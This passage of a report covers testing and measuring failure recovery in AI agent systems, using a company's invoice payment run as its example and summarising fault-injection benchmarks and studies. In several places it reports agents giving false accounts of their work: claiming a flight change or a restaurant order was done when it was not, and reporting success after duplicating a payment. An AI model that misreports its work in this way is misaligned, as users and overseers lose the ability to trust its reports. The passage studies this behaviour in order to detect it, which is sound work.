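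The second figure holds only if the backup can take the extra work, even if many other companies switch to it at the same time. The two providers may also rent computers from the same cloud company, in which case their failures aren't independent. A company that relies on a backup should reserve capacity with it and move the most important subtasks first. It should also test the backup model beforehand, including the threshold for human review.

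Workers can also disrupt one another when the provider is running normally. If all six share an account with a limit of 600 calls a minute, one worker stuck in a loop can use the whole allowance. Giving each worker its own limit of 80 calls a minute would leave 120 for the orchestrator, so it could still stop the looping worker.

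## Testing and measuring recovery

Circuit breakers, fencing tokens and backup providers matter only when something fails, so a company may not discover a mistake in one of them until then. The payment run could pay 200 invoices correctly every week for a year without the orchestrator ever restarting or the treasury officer's deputy having to make a decision. Those 52 runs would be good evidence that the workers can pay invoices but little evidence that the system can recover from a failure.

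### Mistakes in the code that handles errors

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, showed how much damage untested recovery can do. They studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. In 48 of these, all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of those 48 (92 percent), the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly. Bad error handling contributed to only 25 percent of the other failures.

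Many of the mistakes were trivial. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, the code for dealing with the error ignored it, shut down the whole system unnecessarily, or still contained a programmer's note to finish writing it. In one case, the unfinished code took down a cluster of 4,000 computers, and an operator had to log in to every one of them to clean up. In another 23 percent of the failures, running the faulty code even once would have exposed the mistake. Simple checks and tests could have caught the mistakes behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures.

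Other mistakes were harder to foresee. In one case, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupted. The central server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as lost for everyone. An orchestrator could make a similar mistake by discarding entries in the supplier register because one faulty worker kept reporting them as wrong.

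Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each piece of error-handling code and working out how to trigger it, because random faults may never reach it. This is often easy, since three computers were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures they studied, and a small automated test could reproduce 77 percent. But most failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order, so testing one fault at a time would miss many of them.

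The study left out all the errors that software handled correctly, so the 92 percent figure isn't the chance that error handling fails. The figure also applies only partly to agents, because only one of the 48 catastrophic failures was a wrong result, whereas wrong output was the most common failure in the agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The company therefore has to test both the error handlers in a harness and faults that produce no error message.

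### Fault injection, step by step

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and observing how the system responds. When engineers do this to live services, they call it chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to a set of Netflix programs called the Simian Army. Fault injection for the payment run should start on test copies of the bank, the ledger and the supplier register, where mistakes do no harm.

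To test a lost reply, the company could proceed like this:

1. Choose the fault and the step. The test bank pays invoice 4471 and drops its reply.
2. Decide how long the fault lasts. If only the first reply disappears, asking again will solve the problem. If every reply disappears, the orchestrator will eventually have to escalate.
3. Write down the expected response before the run. The harness should ask the bank for the payment's status or resend the request with its original key, and Harlow Limited should receive €4,000 once.
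4. Run the task several times without the fault and several times with it. If it often fails without the fault too, the test reveals little about recovery.
5. Inspect the bank's payments, the ledger and the sent emails as well as the final report, because agents often report success after duplicating an action.

The test faults should resemble real ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) takes its mix of faults from incidents in 1,774 software projects that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also varies whether a fault is permanent, temporary or intermittent. To compare two recovery methods, the company should give both the same faults at the same steps, as Babu and Agrawal did.

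The company should also check that the final inspection catches errors, for example by adding a duplicate payment to the test bank's records and confirming that the inspection finds it.

A few successful runs aren't enough to rule out a flaw. If a flaw causes a failure in 5 percent of runs, there is a 60 percent chance that ten runs will miss it. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

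### Whether the agent could have known

An agent that relies on false information may have ignored contrary evidence, or it may never have received any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in simulated airline and retail customer service. In one test, an agent asks a tool to change a flight reservation, and the tool reports success without changing anything. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, but some agents tell the customer the flight has been changed before checking.

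Among 1,191 runs with a fault, He and colleagues found 44 in which an agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27.

If the contrary evidence comes too late, the harness should read the reservation again before the agent replies. If the agent had the evidence and overlooked it, a separate reviewer may help more. A test log should therefore record when the false information arrived, when the agent first used it, and when the contrary evidence appeared.

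Wang and colleagues found that 72 percent of failed runs contained contrary evidence before the failure, but some of that evidence may have arrived after the agent had already acted on its mistake.

### A test plan for the payment run

Six faults cover much of what could go wrong in the payment run:

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | The test bank pays invoice 4471 but drops its reply | The bank's records show one payment of €4,000, and the ledger has one matching entry |
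| Wrong but plausible bank details | The register returns Harlow Holdings' account for Harlow Limited | No money goes to Harlow Holdings, and Harlow Limited is either paid correctly or on the list of unpaid invoices |
| Silent worker | The payment worker freezes at 15:02 and resumes at 15:14 | Another worker takes over by 15:12, the first worker's late requests fail, and no supplier receives two payments |
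| Provider outage | The model provider rejects every call from 15:30 | Retries stay within the recovery budget, and by 17:00 the harness has stopped safely and reported what is unpaid, without using the model |
| Absent treasury officer | The officer never answers a question about a suspicious invoice | The deputy receives the question by 16:00, the payment stays on hold if neither replies, and the other payments continue |
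| Orchestrator crash | A test program kills the orchestrator after the bank accepts payment 121 but before the harness records it | After the restart, nobody sends payment 121 again, and the ledger matches the bank's records |

The criteria mostly describe the state of the outside systems, so the orchestrator can pass by any safe route.

The company should then test faults in combination, since real failures often result from more than one event. Six faults give 30 ordered pairs, and some are more dangerous than others. For example, if the bank's reply is lost and the orchestrator then crashes, the new orchestrator has to identify the unresolved payment from stored records.

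The fifth test needs only a simulated officer who never replies. The company also needs occasional drills with the real officer and deputy to measure how long they take to notice a message and make a decision.

### What to measure

The share of tasks completed doesn't show how much damage or human work went into completing them. The company should also track several other measures, each of which can mislead by itself:

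| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery success rate | Failures repaired, divided by failures detected | It leaves out failures that nobody detected |
| Silent failure rate | Wrong results returned as successes, divided by all completed results | A system that completes almost nothing can score zero |
| Duplicated or unreversed effects | Outside actions that happened twice, or that someone should have undone but didn't | The count is too low if the outside records are incomplete |
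| Time to detect | Time from the fault to the first correct alarm | Constant alarms make it look short |
| Time to recover | Time from the alarm to normal or safely reduced service | A fast recovery may have repeated a payment |
| Human minutes per completed task | All time people spend on reviews, repairs and false alarms, divided by tasks completed | It leaves out time spent waiting for a person |
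| pass^k | Share of tasks that succeed in every one of k repeated runs | It falls as k rises, so only scores with the same k are comparable |

The first two definitions come from Babu and Agrawal. The first, recovery success rate, counts only the failures that the orchestrator detects, so it can overstate how well the system recovers. If a tester causes 100 failures and the orchestrator detects 20 and repairs 18, its recovery success rate is 90 percent, even though it repaired only 18 percent of the failures. In a fault-injection test, the company knows the total number of failures and can report both figures.

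If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time therefore has a 43 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Many benchmarks instead use pass@k, the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of k runs. With p = 0.5, pass@3 is 87.5 percent and pass^3 is 12.5 percent. Pass@k is relevant when failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognize the successful one. It is the wrong measure for the payment run, because a failed first attempt may already have paid the wrong supplier.

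### Availability

Engineers often combine failures and repairs in a single figure called availability, the share of time that a service is working:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long a service works on average before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays down on average. If a service works for 50 hours between failures and each repair takes 5 hours, its availability is 50/55, or 90.9 percent. Cutting the repair time to 30 minutes raises availability to 99.0 percent. To reach the same availability with 5-hour repairs, the service would have to work for 500 hours between failures, ten times as long.

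Repair time has to include the time before anyone notices the failure. The shortest silent incident that Wu documented in a personal assistant lasted 13 hours. If each failure in this example went unnoticed for that long, availability would be 79 percent, even if the fix itself took 30 minutes.

Availability also doesn't measure whether the service works correctly. A payment worker that sends money to the wrong accounts all afternoon may count as fully available. And the formula weights every hour equally, although a half-hour outage at 16:45 would make the company miss its deadline and one at midnight would do no harm.

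### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

Injected faults may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a desktop computer. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

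For each failed run, Hu and colleagues found the decisive mistake and corrected any unrelated earlier ones. They then replayed the run to various points, up to 25 steps after the mistake, which produced 2,250 faulty states. From each state, the agent that had made the mistake took over, with a record of the earlier steps but no warning that anything was wrong. It had up to 100 more steps to finish the task.

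The table gives each agent's lowest and highest results across the takeover points. Completion means success in at least one of three runs:

| Agent | Noticed the mistake | Completed the task | Completed ordinary tasks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16–32% | 19–26% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19–44% | 0–8% | 69% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8–19% | 7–23% | 67% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 22–33% | 2–6% | 18% |
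| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14–26% | 0–1% | 9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14–26% | 0–1% | 5% |

The last column makes recovery look worse than it is, because the recovery tests included only tasks the agent had already failed, and these tasks usually combined several ordinary ones. Still, an agent that is good at ordinary tasks isn't necessarily good at noticing its mistakes. Kimi-K3 did much better than OpenCUA-72B from a clean start but noticed fewer of its own errors.

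Agents completed the task only slightly more often when they recognized a problem (15.6 percent of runs) than when they didn't (12.2 percent). They often identified the problem but left the faulty data in place or repaired only some of its consequences. Hu and colleagues counted an agent as aware only if it explicitly recognized the problem, so some of the "unaware" agents may have fixed it without saying so.

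The mistakes were also hard to notice. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing a record from the wrong year, made up 57 percent of the mistakes. The median mistake became apparent only 17 steps after it was made. Tests that inject an invalid click and check whether the agent tries again would miss most of this difficulty.

Training on examples of recovery seems to help. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 8,600 runs in which an agent had made a mistake and later repaired it. The share of its own mistakes that the model noticed rose on average from 19.9 to 35.2 percent. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised it to only 23.6 percent. The recovery-trained model still completed less than 5 percent of the tasks at every takeover point.

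### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that notices a mistake may need to return to the point before it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) built a test called ReTrace to measure whether agents can do this with only a mouse and keyboard. They stopped a successful run partway through, had a model take it off course, and gave the agent under test a few steps to recover. They then replayed the rest of the original run, and counted the earlier state as restored if the task succeeded and the screen matched the one from before the detour. The replay can reveal changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file.

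Agents rarely returned to the earlier state unless Bang and colleagues told them to. Without instructions, EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1 percent of the time on average. When agents received an explicit instruction and a picture of the target state, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best agents often failed. An agent that repaired the mistake by continuing forward would also have failed this test, so the low score without instructions doesn't mean that the agents couldn't have finished the task.

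Adding a recovery step to full tasks made little difference to success rates, which went from 70.3 to 71.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 54.9 to 51.6 percent for EvoCUA-32B. Each figure averages only two rounds of testing, so both changes could be due to chance. Poor recovery could plausibly still do harm, since agents sometimes carried on as if they had reached the right state when they hadn't.

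Knowing the cause of a failure may make a second attempt more useful. *CUADebug* (2026) found that desktop agents completed more tasks when they retried with guidance about the original mistake. However, the methods it compared differed in several ways, so the guidance may not explain all of the improvement.

### How realistic the tests are

Recovery is a recent subject for agent benchmarks. *ReliabilityBench* compares itself with six earlier benchmarks, one of which measured consistency across repeated runs and another of which injected faults to a limited extent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds more research on storing and retrieving this information than on repairing it. It proposes scoring agents on whether they change and restore their stored records correctly, as well as on their answers.

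Most of the experiments use simulated tools, including nearly all those on duplicated payments, on matching responses to failures, and on lost or altered messages between agents. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a more realistic testbed that makes real calls to a computer's operating system, but the researchers still control when the fault occurs and how long it lasts.

The two desktop studies also needed runs they could repeat exactly. Hu and colleagues switched off automatic updates and notifications, while Bang and colleagues discarded runs that didn't succeed on every replay. This makes the comparisons fairer but removes much of what makes real recovery difficult, such as a supplier's decision to refuse a refund, which can't be replayed.

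Very few of the tests include a person. Li simulated the human operator, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed how accurate reviewers would be, so neither can show how a tired treasury officer would handle 28 alarms at 15:00. Dissanayake and colleagues studied real people, but only on short programming tasks.

Much of this research consists of preprints that haven't been peer-reviewed, and stronger models have come out since many of the experiments. The exact failure rates will probably go out of date quickly, but problems such as a timeout that contains no information will remain.

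### What companies do in practice

Many companies avoid relying on long automatic recoveries. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in regular or trial use. Of the 60 who answered a question about step limits, 68 percent said their agents take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes. If each step is 99 percent reliable, a run of 10 steps has about a 90 percent chance of having no errors.

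Teams also limit the harm an agent can do. One agent that investigates technical incidents writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Other agents' changes must pass automatic checks in an isolated copy of the system before they take effect. These restrictions leave much less to undo but also limit how much work the agents can take over.

Of 31 respondents, 74 percent used human review to evaluate their agents, and 52 percent used another AI model, often alongside human review. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on methods such as user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions in live use. These methods can reveal everyday mistakes, but they reveal little about how an agent would handle a failure that hasn't happened yet, such as a bank outage.

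Pan and colleagues didn't measure how often these systems failed or recovered, so the survey can't show whether short runs and human review work better than the alternatives. The participants came largely from the researchers' own networks, and the answers date from 2025.

Some of the teams found that a newer model could break an agent that worked well with the old one, and at least one kept older models running for this reason. A company should therefore repeat its recovery tests whenever it changes a model.
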